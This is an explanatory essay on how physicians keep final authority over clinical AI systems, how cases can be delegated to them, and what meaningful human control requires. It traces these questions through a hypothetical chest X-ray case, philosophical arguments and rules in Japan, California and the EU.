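# Physician final authority and case-by-case delegation in clinical AI systems

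## The three parts of the arrangement

Clinical AI systems read scans, sort referrals, flag drug interactions or suggest diagnoses and treatments. When a physician works with such a system, the hospital has to settle which of them decides, in which cases, and what the physician may ask of the system. One arrangement has three parts. The physician keeps *final authority*, the power to accept, change or reject what the AI proposes before it takes effect on the patient. Under *case-by-case delegation*, the AI may be given individual cases to decide. The physician can also make a *request for reasons*, asking the system why it proposed something, made a decision or declined a case. A system can have any one of these parts without the others.

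### One chest film under three set-ups

In a hypothetical case, a general practitioner (GP) sends a 61-year-old woman for a chest X-ray after she has coughed for a month. The X-ray shows a faint shadow high in her right lung, half hidden by the collarbone. The shadow could be an old scar or an early cancer, but the AI rates the X-ray as normal.

Suppose first that the AI advises and a radiologist decides. He opens the film with the AI's rating beside it and writes his report, and the GP receives nothing until he signs. This is the simplest form of final authority. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026), a proposal for how hospitals should govern such tools, states the rule strictly: an AI output cannot by itself commit a patient to action, and the physician has to interpret it and answer for what follows. *Sign-off* here means the physician's recorded approval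 of an AI output, whether or not he examined the case. At the end of a long list, the radiologist may see the word "normal", glance at the film and sign, leaving the same record as if he had studied the image for five minutes.

In another arrangement, the AI decides some films and the radiologist decides the rest. If this film goes to the AI, the GP receives a report of a normal chest and no radiologist opens the image. The AI "decides" only in the sense that its output takes effect without anyone's approval. *Case-by-case delegation* means letting the AI decide a particular patient, scan or request while the physician decides others. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argued for a division of this sort in a 2025 editorial, which the Radiological Society of North America summarised in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). In their case allocation model, the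 AI handles some cases entirely, a radiologist handles others, and the two share the remainder. Their argument starts from disappointment with AI as an assistant, because Rajpurkar says radiologists do not know when to trust the program and when to trust themselves.

Pan and colleagues would delegate much less. They argue that no hospital should delegate final diagnosis, chemotherapy dosing or decisions to withhold urgent care, and would leave AI tasks such as scheduling follow-ups and sorting stable outpatient referrals. On a plain reading, that rules out the report the GP has just received. The disagreement is so far a matter of judgement, since Pan and colleagues collected no data, and Rajpurkar and Topol ask for pilot programmes to test their own models.

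In the last set-up, the AI decides every film under rules that the radiologists gave it. A year ago they settled which findings it should report, how large a nodule must be before it recommends a CT scan, and how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more cancer. The program applies these rules to thousands of patients, including this woman, whose film none of those radiologists has looked at. This is *standing delegation*, a rule fixed in advance under which the AI decides every case of a given kind, which here means every film. *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar design, in which developers hold a session to draw out people's values, build those values into the machine, and leave it to work alone until the next session. Anyone can then trace a decision back to the session in which people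 stated their values. That holds only if the session captured those values and the machine follows them, and in 2020 van der Waa and colleagues thought the design impossible to implement effectively.

### Who picks the case

If the AI decides any cases, someone or something has to choose which ones. There are four ways to do this, and they leave the physician in quite different positions.

The physician can hand a case over on the spot. For example, a radiologist working through his list comes to a routine follow-up film and passes it to the AI. He has seen the request, and perhaps the image, before the decision takes effect, and he can take the case back until the report goes out. But this takes attention, because he must look at a film fairly closely to know that it is safe to hand over, and by then he has done part of the work of reading it. A related difficulty arises when a human supervises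 a machine and must be ready to take over. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that supervisors lose track when they have too much to follow and get drowsy when they have too little to do, and in both cases the machine ends up making, by default, decisions that the supervisor should have made.

A physician or hospital can instead set a standing rule, such as letting the AI decide all chest films of patients under 40 who have no symptoms. No physician then sees each case before the AI decides it. Whoever set the rule can withdraw it for future patients at any time, but someone will revisit a past decision only if there is a reason to look, for example if the patient develops a cough, the GP calls, or an auditor happens to select that film. Pan and colleagues therefore want delegated tasks to have audit trails and later monitoring, and want cases to go to a clinician when data are missing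 or the patient's condition changes.

A standing rule can let the AI's own output determine which cases it decides. "The AI decides films of patients under 40" depends on a fact that anyone can check, whereas "The AI decides every film that it rates normal" depends on the AI's reading. The department sets the threshold for a normal rating, but if the AI misses a shadow, it rates the film normal and nobody opens it. *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes three pathways for allocating cases that Rajpurkar and Topol propose. The first is this rule-out of normal films, and the others assign readers by risk and allocate cases dynamically by complexity.

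In dynamic allocation, one form of letting the system choose, the program assesses how complex, uncertain and sensitive each case is as it arrives. It then either keeps the case or, if it should not decide the case itself, hands it to the physician, which is called *deferral*. In one design by van der Waa and colleagues, the human is free to do other work until the machine detects a morally sensitive decision, explains the situation and brings the human in to decide jointly with it. The physician sees everything in the deferred cases before it takes effect, but sees nothing of the cases the system keeps. Van der Waa and colleagues list the physician's inability to intervene in the machine's work as a drawback. The handover also takes time, which a bleeding patient may not have.

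The remaining possibility is a trained deferral model. Developers take past cases for which they have the AI's answer, the physicians' answers and the correct answer, and train a model to predict whether the AI or the physician will do better on a new case. A simple confidence test, such as sending the radiologist every case below 90 per cent, uses only the AI's confidence. A trained model can also account for how well the physician is likely to do. It may leave a hard film to the AI because radiologists do badly on such films too, or send the radiologist an apparently easy one because the AI tends to miss shadows behind the collarbone. As with a simpler test, the radiologist has the last word on the cases that reach him, but he cannot read the rule that selects them because the model learned it from past cases.

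Whether a physician can take a decision back also depends on what happens if he does nothing. The American Medical Association (AMA) built its classification of autonomous AI around this point in *Appendix S Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, its guidance on describing AI services in American medical procedure codes. At Level I, the AI offers a diagnosis or a plan, and a physician or other qualified professional must act before it takes effect. At Level II, the AI starts the process and gives an alert or an opportunity to override. At Level III, the AI starts management, and a professional who objects must take the initiative to contest it. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, later revisions sharpened the definitions and kept the core structure.

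Under the definition used here, the physician keeps final authority at Level I, and also at Level II if the alert arrives before the AI's decision takes effect. Level III gives the physician a right to object, which is weaker. It is weaker still for the woman with the cough, because a false "normal" harms her when nobody orders a CT scan, and there is no action for anyone to stop.

### Three things called reasons

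Suppose the radiologist does see her film and asks the system for its reasons. He could be asking for any of three things.

The physician may want to know the reason for the AI's recommendation. The explanation might be a sentence (no opacity, heart of normal size) or a coloured map of the areas that most influenced the result. He can compare either with the image, and a map that is blank behind the collarbone might even prompt him to look there.

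The physician may want to know how sure the system is. It might report a 3 per cent chance of cancer, but that number contains no information about the shadow on the film. It helps only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that about three in a hundred of the films it rates at 3 per cent turn out to show cancer. Pan and colleagues warn that generative systems, which write fluent text, can express confidence that the evidence does not support. They want physicians to treat such signals as a guide to reliability, never as a substitute for the truth.

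The radiologist may also ask why a case came to him, or why the AI kept it. The image may have been blurred, the patient may have been unlike those in the training data, or radiologists may usually outperform the program on similar films. Each reason would lead him to look for something different, but he can't tell which applies if the film arrives without an explanation. Explaining the AI's recommendation about the lung would not tell him why the case was allocated as it was.

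*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* reports an experiment on this last kind of reason. In simulated firefighting, 72 participants worked with programs that allocated decisions either to themselves or to the human. The programs presented each allocation with no additional information, with the features that had contributed to it, or with the potential consequences. Participants' moral trust, agreement and control were higher with the less autonomous program. The experiment did not involve patient care, so it is at most weak evidence about hospitals.

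An AI's reasons also influence the physician who hears them. Van der Waa and colleagues imagine a surgeon who interrupts a surgical robot to repair a complication. The robot then reports that the repair would reduce the patient's quality of life in a way that conflicts with the patient's earlier decision. The surgeon now has more information, but the robot selected it, and the paper lists unintended bias among the risks. Cases that the AI keeps present a more basic problem, because no physician is looking at the film and so nobody asks the AI for its reasons.

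### Meaningful human control

The standard for judging such arrangements, *meaningful human control*, requires that people, not computers, stay in control of relevant decisions and so remain morally responsible for them. It comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Filling the Empty Box* credits the British organisation Article 36 with putting the idea at the centre of that debate. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) demanded such control over each individual attack. It observed that some human would always set parameters for a weapon's mission, but that this alone was clearly not enough. The operator also needed to know, among other things, why the system had suggested a given target. Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing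 paper for a United Nations meeting in April 2016, added the case of a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness, and denied that this was control in any substantive sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) explains why a human "in the loop" can lack meaningful control. The person may have no influence over the most important parts of the process, have too little information and too few options, be unable to respond well under the circumstances, or not appreciate what the system can really do. Holding someone responsible who lacked the relevant knowledge and opportunity would also be unfair, and hard to enforce in court. The paper therefore proposes two conditions, that the system respond to the relevant human moral reasons (tracking) and that its actions lead back to at least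 one person with a proper moral understanding of them (tracing).

UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, noted that people used the phrase "meaningful human control" for control over weapon systems, over their critical functions and over individual attacks, often without specifying which. According to a commentary from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the concept always concerned processes and rules that humans make and govern, and never required a human to pull the trigger for every shot. In the clinic, that reading could allow a well-made standing delegation. Article 36's insistence on control over individual attacks suggests instead that a physician should look at each patient's film.

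The meaning of "meaningful human control" is not settled in medicine either. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, reviewed 42 health-related publications that used the term and found that many never explained what it meant. They also note that medicine differs from the military case because failing to act can itself gravely harm a patient, and because the patient's wishes carry a weight that has no military equivalent.

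For the woman with the cough, all three set-ups may lead to the same result. If the radiologist with full final authority follows the AI's rating, her GP gets the same normal report as if no radiologist had been involved. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other information contradicts it, makes this a realistic possibility. The radiologist's authority alters her care only if he sees the film in time, disagrees with the AI's rating and acts on that disagreement. His signature does not show whether he did. A low *override rate*, the share of AI outputs that physicians reject or change, does not show it either, since physicians who overrule two in a hundred may be supervising an excellent program or hardly looking at the films. The evidence therefore has to show when final authority changes what happens to the patient, which is a narrower question than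 who holds it.

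## Philosophical arguments on whether the last word is control

A radiologist with final authority can sign a report as "normal" or write something else. Much of the philosophical argument about clinical AI concerns what the radiologist needs besides that power to have control over the patient's care.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their two conditions from an older debate about when people are morally responsible for what they do. In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that responsibility rests on "guidance control", which means that the action comes from a process that is the person's own and responds to reasons. A person can have guidance control even without being able to act otherwise. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) explains that the 2018 account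 extends this idea from one person's actions to a whole arrangement of people and machines.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons change, the system's behaviour should change too. "System" here means more than software. In a radiology department, it includes the program, the radiologist, the list he has to clear and the rules about how long he may take.

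To test this in the case of the woman with the cough, suppose her request form had also mentioned coughing up blood and weight loss. A radiologist who read the form would search the upper lung harder, and might recommend a CT scan whatever the program's rating. But if he signs off a film every twenty seconds because the program rated it "normal", her GP gets the same report as before. He was free to overrule the program in both versions, but tracking still fails because a reason he himself would think decisive cannot affect the outcome.

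The tracing condition requires someone in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can really do and to know they are responsible for its behaviour. A name on the report is not enough to meet it. Hille and colleagues point out that writers who cite the condition do not always mention this demand for moral understanding.

Suppose the radiologist reads carefully, but nobody has told him that the program tends to miss shadows behind the collarbone. He then trusts its "normal" results even where they are least reliable. The developer knows about the weakness but has never seen this department's patients, and the manager who bought the program knows mainly how many films it processes in an hour. Each of them understands only part of what is needed, even though the radiologist could have overruled the program at any time.

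Neither condition mentions a physician's approval of each case. The person in the chain could be the head of department who set up a standing delegation, so the reading of a film that no radiologist opens might meet both conditions. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that in medicine, physicians in particular need to have the control. Tracing responsibility to a lawmaker, for example, is not enough for them, because a lawmaker cannot answer for what happens between a clinician, a patient and a program. They make this point in a footnote, though much of the dispute about delegation depends on it.

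### The 2023 review

Writers on health have seldom gone into this much detail. Of the 42 publications that Hille and colleagues reviewed, all from 2016 to 2021, 28 had only one or two paragraphs on meaningful human control, and eight mentioned tracking or tracing. Of the 168 passages the reviewers coded, 124 gave no purpose for the control and 146 were vague about its timing. Writers who named someone in control usually named clinicians (25 mentions), rather than patients (five) or designers (four). Passages that endorsed the concept as a guiding principle outnumbered critical ones by 59 to 6, even though the literature seldom defined it clearly.

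Hille and colleagues concluded that there is no robust concept of meaningful human control in health, and proposed separating three activities. *Enabling* control means creating the conditions for it. For the chest film, a hospital would do this by telling the radiologist about the collarbone problem and leaving him time to look. *Exercising* control is what he then does with the film. *Evaluating* control means checking afterwards whether he had it and used it, for instance by auditing signed reports. There is little literature on evaluation, and the reviewers could name only one kind of evaluator, executive authorities, which came up twice.

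Because they searched for the exact phrase, and only up to September 2021, they may have missed work on the same problem under other names. But their warning about a "labelling gap" does not depend on the sample. A hospital could establish that a system is under meaningful human control and treat that label as proof that using the system is right, even though a radiologist might have excellent control over a program that does not help patients.

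### When physician and program disagree

Matthias Braun and Patrik Hummel, who co-wrote the review, had earlier set out with others what control over decision support should involve. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio identify three elements in that account: a legally accountable human, patients' say over their data, and clinicians' authority to decide when to follow the AI and when to depart from it. They object that the account is too general to establish whether the clinicians who use a particular system actually control it.

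Physicians who have the authority to overrule a program may still find it hard to use. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, ask what a physician should do when he and the program disagree and neither has made an error. In their example, a physician uses a program as a second opinion on breast cancer. With one patient, he copies her earlier treatments wrongly from the file, and the program is right. With another, the program misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in a woman who has no complaints. The obvious solution in both cases is to side with whichever has not erred. With a third patient, the physician finds no cancer and the program reports an early one. He can see how it reached that result, and he is not certain enough to dismiss it.

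Two colleagues who disagree can exchange reasons until one changes his mind. A physician cannot do that with a neural network, so he has to defend his own view against a result he cannot question, and the burden of proof shifts to him. Kempt and colleagues expect this to do damage in two ways, even though physicians formally keep the last word. They may stop proposing rare diagnoses, because being wrong against the program's advice has worse consequences for them than being wrong alone. Or they may wait for the program's suggestion and then agree, which reduces their control to confirming or denying it.

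According to Kempt and colleagues, Braun's group rejected the idea that such conflicts are a special problem. The group argued that "conflicting diagnoses" is a misnomer because medicine seldom offers a single correct way forward and diagnoses are judgements of relative certainty. Kempt and colleagues reply that physicians perceive a conflict anyway and that hospital norms have to account for this perception. Their reply is a plausible claim about how physicians behave, but they offer no observations of physicians to support it.

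Their remedy is *meaningful disagreement*, in which the physician understands how the program reached its diagnosis well enough to see it as reasonable. He still has the last word, including a "prerogative to be wrong", because only he can take responsibility. But he owes reasons for rejecting a reasonable suggestion, as he would for rejecting a colleague's second opinion. On this view, the request for reasons is part of control. If the program outputs only the word "normal", a radiologist who suspects a shadow has no reasoning to disagree with.

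The duty to justify a rejection is in tension with the worry about the burden of proof. Kempt and colleagues say that the duty is ethical and does not imply that the program's judgment is better. But a radiologist with forty films left may not feel the difference if she must give a reason for every "no" and none for a "yes". Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* that this kind of workflow, in which accepted findings advance automatically and only disagreement needs a justification, can determine whether clinicians accept a finding. A hospital could ask for a brief reason for either answer, which would meet both concerns but take some time.

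The right to disagree also does not help when the physician and the program make the same error. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate by Rosenbacke and others that such "false confirmation" occurs in 5 to 30 per cent of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the physician and the program are. If the radiologist also missed the shadow, the program's "normal" result reassures him, and he has nothing to disagree with.

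### The patient's reasons

Salloch and Eriksen (2024) argue in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* that the patient should be a "fellow worker" in interpreting what the AI proposes. They draw on Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, treating reasoning as something people do with others who are free to contest it. Patients mostly contribute their preferences in ordinary shared decision-making, but Salloch and Eriksen would also treat their statements as claims about the facts. A patient need not know medicine to ask what else could be causing her cough, or whether the program took the cough into account.

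Salloch and Eriksen expect patients' questions to counter automation bias. Studies of accountability have found that people reason more carefully when they know they will have to give reasons but not which ones. Salloch and Eriksen report that informing physicians about automation bias has had little success, and that letting them experience a program's failures helps mainly with recommendations of the same kind as those that failed. Patients' questions are harder to prepare for, so a physician who expects them has to work out his own justification.

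One could object that this asks too much of a busy clinic or a very ill patient. Salloch and Eriksen reply that physicians and patients already reason together in a rudimentary way, and that the demand has to fit with others, such as efficiency. They admit that the proposal is vague about institutions, but say it must be, since screening and choosing a treatment call for different procedures. They also deny that it makes patients liable for bad decisions, since one can ask a person to respond to reasons without holding her accountable for the result.

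A harder problem is that many AI outputs take effect without a conversation between physician and patient. The radiologist never meets the woman with the cough. Her GP sees her, but by then the report has arrived, and the GP may not know that a program was involved. Salloch and Eriksen see some chance for radiology patients to give feedback to designers, but this would come too late for her. Where physicians and patients do talk, the proposal would be easy to test, though Salloch and Eriksen report no such experiment. Researchers could have physicians justify AI-supported decisions to patients who ask questions, and count how many wrong outputs the physicians catch.

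Pozzi and Santoni de Sio go further and make the patient's contribution a condition of control. A system can respond only to reasons that reach it, and some never do because people with power over the decision give a patient's or clinician's word less credit than it deserves. Philosophers call this *epistemic injustice*, a wrong done to someone as a knower. When it keeps out relevant reasons, the tracking condition fails, no matter who has final authority.

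Pozzi and Santoni de Sio use the case of NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse in the United States. One hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis after she received a high score, without giving her the chance to explain. It later turned out that her pet's medication was on her record and had contributed to the score. Long journeys to a pharmacy can also raise a patient's score, although people in rural areas often have no alternative. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio also cite a study in which 20 per cent of the patients flagged for presumed "shopping" among doctors and pharmacies had a cancer diagnosis.

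They describe several ways in which a patient's reasons go unheard. Staff may treat her as a source of data and disregard what she tells them (the objectification constraint). She may lose the confidence to speak after repeated dismissals (the capacity constraint), or choose to say little because she expects not to be taken seriously (the self-silencing constraint).

Physicians are constrained as well. A doctor may be formally allowed to prescribe against a high score, but doing so exposes him to legal liability, and he could lose his licence. He might have time to think, know exactly why the score is wrong, and still feel unable to act on that knowledge. The tracing condition could be met, since he understands the system and his own responsibility, but his reasons do not determine what happens to the patient, which makes this the clearest example in these arguments of final authority without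 control.

The part about patients' silence is weaker. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite research in which clinicians declined to prescribe, or closed off communication, after seeing a worrying score. They infer that patients then censor themselves, an inference they call "not too far-fetched". They also accept that testimony may play a subordinate role in radiology. Building justice into the definition of control creates another problem, because how a hospital treats its patients could then count against a system even where it had no effect on the decision. A narrower claim avoids this problem and is easier to test: if only the patient knows something relevant, that information must be able to change the decision.

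### What a physician cannot hand over

Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that the clinician, not an AI, must decide what should be done for a particular patient. They draw on the physician and ethicist Edmund Pellegrino, who divided clinical judgement into the questions of what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI can help with the first two. The third requires weighing the evidence against the patient's values and circumstances and taking responsibility for the choice. They argue that an AI cannot be held responsible because it lacks consciousness, cannot respond to suffering as a person would, and does not have the practical wisdom to see when a protocol should give way.

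Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, give a different argument for the premise about responsibility. They hold that a responsible agent must have a normal capacity to deliberate and be aware of that capacity as its own. AI systems lack this awareness, and nobody would regard a harmful event as the system's own deed, so blaming the system would communicate nothing to society. People may suspend, reprogram or destroy a dangerous program, but they keep the duties themselves. Verdicchio and Perin also oppose fully automated systems in medicine.

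One objection is that physicians are tired and biased too, so little is lost if they defer to an accurate program. Omeljančiuk and colleagues answer that these weaknesses persist when physicians use a program, and lead them to rely on it too much. Another objection is that hospital teams have always shared responsibility. Omeljančiuk and colleagues agree, but reply that each member of a team can in principle explain their contribution and let the others question it, which an opaque program does not allow. If the program is more accurate than the physician, the physician has a duty to consult it but not to defer to it.

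The premise that machines cannot be responsible does not by itself rule out delegation, because a machine can do a task for which a person remains responsible. Pellegrino's three questions also leave more room for delegation than the conclusion suggests, because reading a chest film mostly concerns only one of them, what can be wrong. The argument rules out a program that chooses between surgery and palliative care for the woman with the cough, but it less clearly rules out one that reads her film. Omeljančiuk and colleagues do want a radiologist to be able to read each image against the patient's history, and her case shows why, since nobody will ask what should be done for her if her film is wrongly read as normal.

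Omeljančiuk and colleagues turn the argument into five requirements. Clinical judgement must take precedence over AI output, and no workflow may force clinicians to accept that output. Clinicians must be able to trace outputs and understand their limits, patients must know that AI is in use, and clinicians must be free to choose among the available tools. On the last requirement, they add that a patient's right to consent should not limit the clinician's choice of diagnostic tools, which conflicts with the view that patients should share control.

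### Gaining control by delegating

People often delegate decisions because they want more control, although the discussion so far has made delegation look like a loss of control that physicians should limit. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci named his book *The Control Paradox* after the puzzle that we introduce a technology to increase our control over a task and then fear that we have lost control of the task.

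The argument for delegation is that it can increase a person's control over an outcome. Controlling an outcome means reliably bringing about what one intends in varying circumstances, and doing everything oneself is often a poor way to achieve that. A surgeon who insisted on also giving the anaesthetic would have less control over how the operation turned out. If a delegate does a task better, and the person delegating has chosen well, set limits and can take the task back, delegating brings about more of what that person intended and so increases their control.

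In a hypothetical example, a department wants to find early cancers, and there are 20 among 1,000 films. The program alone would flag 18 of them. A radiologist with the last word wrongly dismisses three of those and finds one that the program missed, so the department finds 16. He had complete authority, but two more women went home with an undetected cancer than if he had accepted the program's results. If his goal was to find cancers, he would have had more control over that by deferring to the program.

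The tracking and tracing conditions permit delegation, since neither requires a human decision in each case. A program that still detects faint shadows at the end of a long day may respond to a tired radiologist's own reasons better than he does. Requiring approval can also harm patients when treatment is urgent. The few critical passages that Hille and colleagues found include an argument that physicians may have to give up meaningful human control in some emergencies for the patient's good.

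One reply is that getting what you want is different from controlling it. A train passenger may reach the next city more reliably than he would by driving, but he does not control the train. Someone who delegates to a system differs from the passenger if the system's output would change when he changed his mind. Suppose the department decides to accept more false alarms to find one more cancer. For the department to have control, someone must be able to change the program's threshold, and the results must change accordingly.

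Finding 18 of 20 cancers is control over the detection rate, but no physician looked at the films of the two women whose cancers were missed. This is a serious complaint. However, four women's cancers are missed in the example when the radiologist has the last word, so the complaint cannot by itself justify giving it back to him. It does give the department a reason to let a patient or GP reopen a case when the cough persists.

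Delegating well also requires knowing how the program performs on similar films in the same hospital, and finding out when that performance changes. Physicians who stop reading normal films may lose the skill they need to notice such a change, and Omeljančiuk and colleagues describe this loss of skill as a documented risk. The case for delegation refutes the view that control requires a physician's approval of every decision. It does not justify handing films to a program whose errors nobody follows up, because the person delegating would not know whether the program was doing what he intended.

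### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisations behind it. In a hospital, the objection would be that giving physicians final authority mainly ensures there is someone to blame.

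Philosophers have often worried about the opposite problem, the *responsibility gap*, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. A physician's signature formally assigns responsibility, but it may assign it to the wrong person. Omeljančiuk and colleagues borrow the phrase "responsibility choreography" for this predicament, in which clinicians remain accountable after they have lost the power to make responsible decisions.

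Whether the objection holds depends on what the physician could have done. If a quota left the radiologist eight seconds for the woman's film and nobody had told him about the collarbone problem, he had no real chance to prevent the error, and blaming him would be unfair. If he had five minutes and spent them on his phone, he had control and failed to use it. If he studied the film, knew the program's weakness and still took the shadow for an old scar, he made an ordinary error of judgement. Kempt and colleagues would hold him responsible for that error but consider him less blameworthy than a physician who had consulted no system.

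Hille and colleagues found two ways of connecting responsibility with control. On the standard view, a clinician is responsible for an outcome only if there was meaningful human control. Some writers also argue that the clinician has a prior duty to ensure such control exists, and can rebut blame by showing that he fulfilled it. That duty would be heavy for a junior radiologist who has no say over quotas or purchases. It better suits the managers who set the quotas and choose the program, and Hille and colleagues presume that others share it with the clinician.

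With NarxCare, the threat of blame affects the physician's decision, because following the score is safe for the physician while departing from it is a personal risk. The threat therefore weakens the control that would make blame fair. How the law assigns liability is a separate question. As a moral objection, the crumple zone applies where working conditions leave the physician without time, knowledge or a safe way to disagree.

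### Conditions that studies could check

These arguments yield a short list of conditions for control:

- The outcome changes when a relevant reason changes. Researchers can add coughed blood to the request form and see whether the report differs.
- The physician has the time and information to form his own view before the output takes effect, and viewing records show that he opened the case.
- The physician, or whoever set up the delegation, knows where the program fails. Researchers can ask him to predict its errors and compare his predictions with its record.
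- Disagreeing with the program costs no more than agreeing with it, whether in clicks, minutes or the risk of sanctions.
- Physicians reject wrong outputs much more often than correct ones, so that their changes improve the result.
- Something that only the patient knows can reach the decision and alter it.
- Where the AI decides alone, someone follows up the results and has the power to reopen a case, change the rule or end the delegation.

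## What laws and professional rules require of the physician's decision

Few of these conditions for control appear in law. Legislators and regulators mostly require one of four things: that a physician decide, that a person be able to overrule the system, that the clinician be able to inspect the basis of a recommendation, or that someone be accountable for the result. A radiologist who signs forty films labeled normal without opening them could break one of these rules while complying with another.

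### A physician must decide

Article 17 of Japan's Medical Practitioners' Act forbids anyone who is not a physician to practise medicine. In December 2018, the Japanese health ministry sent the prefectures a notice on how the article applies to AI programs that support diagnosis and treatment. According to the ministry, such a program only supplies information during the process, and the physician still diagnoses, treats and bears responsibility for the final judgement.

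For the woman with the cough, the notice fits an arrangement where a radiologist reads her film alongside the AI's rating. It is hard to reconcile with sending her GP a report that no radiologist has reviewed, because no licensed person would then have made the diagnosis. The notice settles who is responsible for the report, but it does not describe how the physician should reach the final judgement or ensure that anyone studied the image.

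California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more specific about what the decision-maker must consider. It applies to health insurers, not to physicians treating patients. When an insurer reviews whether a treatment is medically necessary, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity.

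That prohibition covers only decisions to deny, delay or modify care, so on a plain reading an insurer can let software approve the easy requests and pass the rest to a physician. This combines standing delegation with deferral, and the program cannot refuse care by itself. A radiology department that followed the same rule would let the AI send patients for a CT scan by itself but never let it report a film as normal. The rule-out pathway that Rajpurkar and Topol propose does the reverse, since it lets the AI report films as normal by itself.

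The statute lists what the reviewer must consider, so it comes closer to meeting the tracking condition than a law requiring only a signature would. But it sets no minimum time per case, which matters because some insurers' physicians have signed off denials in bulk.

### A person must be able to overrule

The European Union's AI Act puts the weight on the power to intervene. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording as amended up to 27 July 2026. Providers, meaning the companies that put high-risk systems on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to do five things:

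- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

The duty about limitations is probably the most useful for the chest film. A developer who knows that the program misses shadows behind the collarbone would have to make it possible for the hospital to know this too. The duty about automation bias is weaker, since the Act requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of it. A warning in the training material might satisfy that requirement, but Salloch and Eriksen reported that such warnings have had little success.

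*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025), an editorial by specialists in law and legal medicine, concludes that under the Act clinical decision support cannot run fully autonomously and that physicians must oversee it. The Act's wording supports a looser reading. Article 14 refers to "natural persons", not physicians, and qualifies every ability it lists with "as appropriate and proportionate". When a system identifies people remotely by their biometric data, the article requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work, but it has no such rule for medical devices. A hospital could therefore argue that a standing delegation complies if someone monitors the program, can reverse any report and can switch it off. The opposing argument is that nobody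 can override an output "in any particular situation" without learning of the situation in time. No court has yet had occasion to choose between these readings, since Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices.

### When Article 14 will apply to medical devices

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a medical device comes under the high-risk rules if it meets two conditions. It must be an AI system or contain one as a safety component, and European device law must require an outside body to assess it. Most AI devices for imaging and decision support meet both conditions, but some low-risk devices that manufacturers may certify themselves do not.

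The high-risk rules for such products were due to apply from August 2027. An amending regulation of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 August 2028, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms. The rules apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to systems on the Act's separate list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency patient triage.

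Under the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the rules apply to a system already in use before its compliance date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A chest-film program that a private clinic buys in 2027 could therefore run for years without Article 14 applying to it, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

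The content of the duty may also change before 2028. Manufacturers' associations had lobbied for AI requirements for devices to be set through device law alone, and the European Parliament had proposed a change to that effect. According to Taylor Wessing, the final compromise rejected the proposal. The legislators instead allowed the Commission to limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14 on human oversight, where product law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). The Commission must adopt the necessary acts by 2 August 2027. The current device regulation has no article on human oversight of AI, so limiting Article 14 would be hard to justify unless a revised device law added one.

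The Parliament's health committee adopted its position on that revision on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants to remove duplicate requirements in the AI Act and device law, and to have the Commission propose AI rules tailored to devices. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament expected to vote between 14 and 17 December and could then negotiate with the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

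### The patient's right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's data protection law, gives people, including patients, the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Such a decision may use health data only if the patient explicitly consents or a law that serves a substantial public interest allows it, and both cases require suitable safeguards. Where the decision rests on consent, patients can also demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

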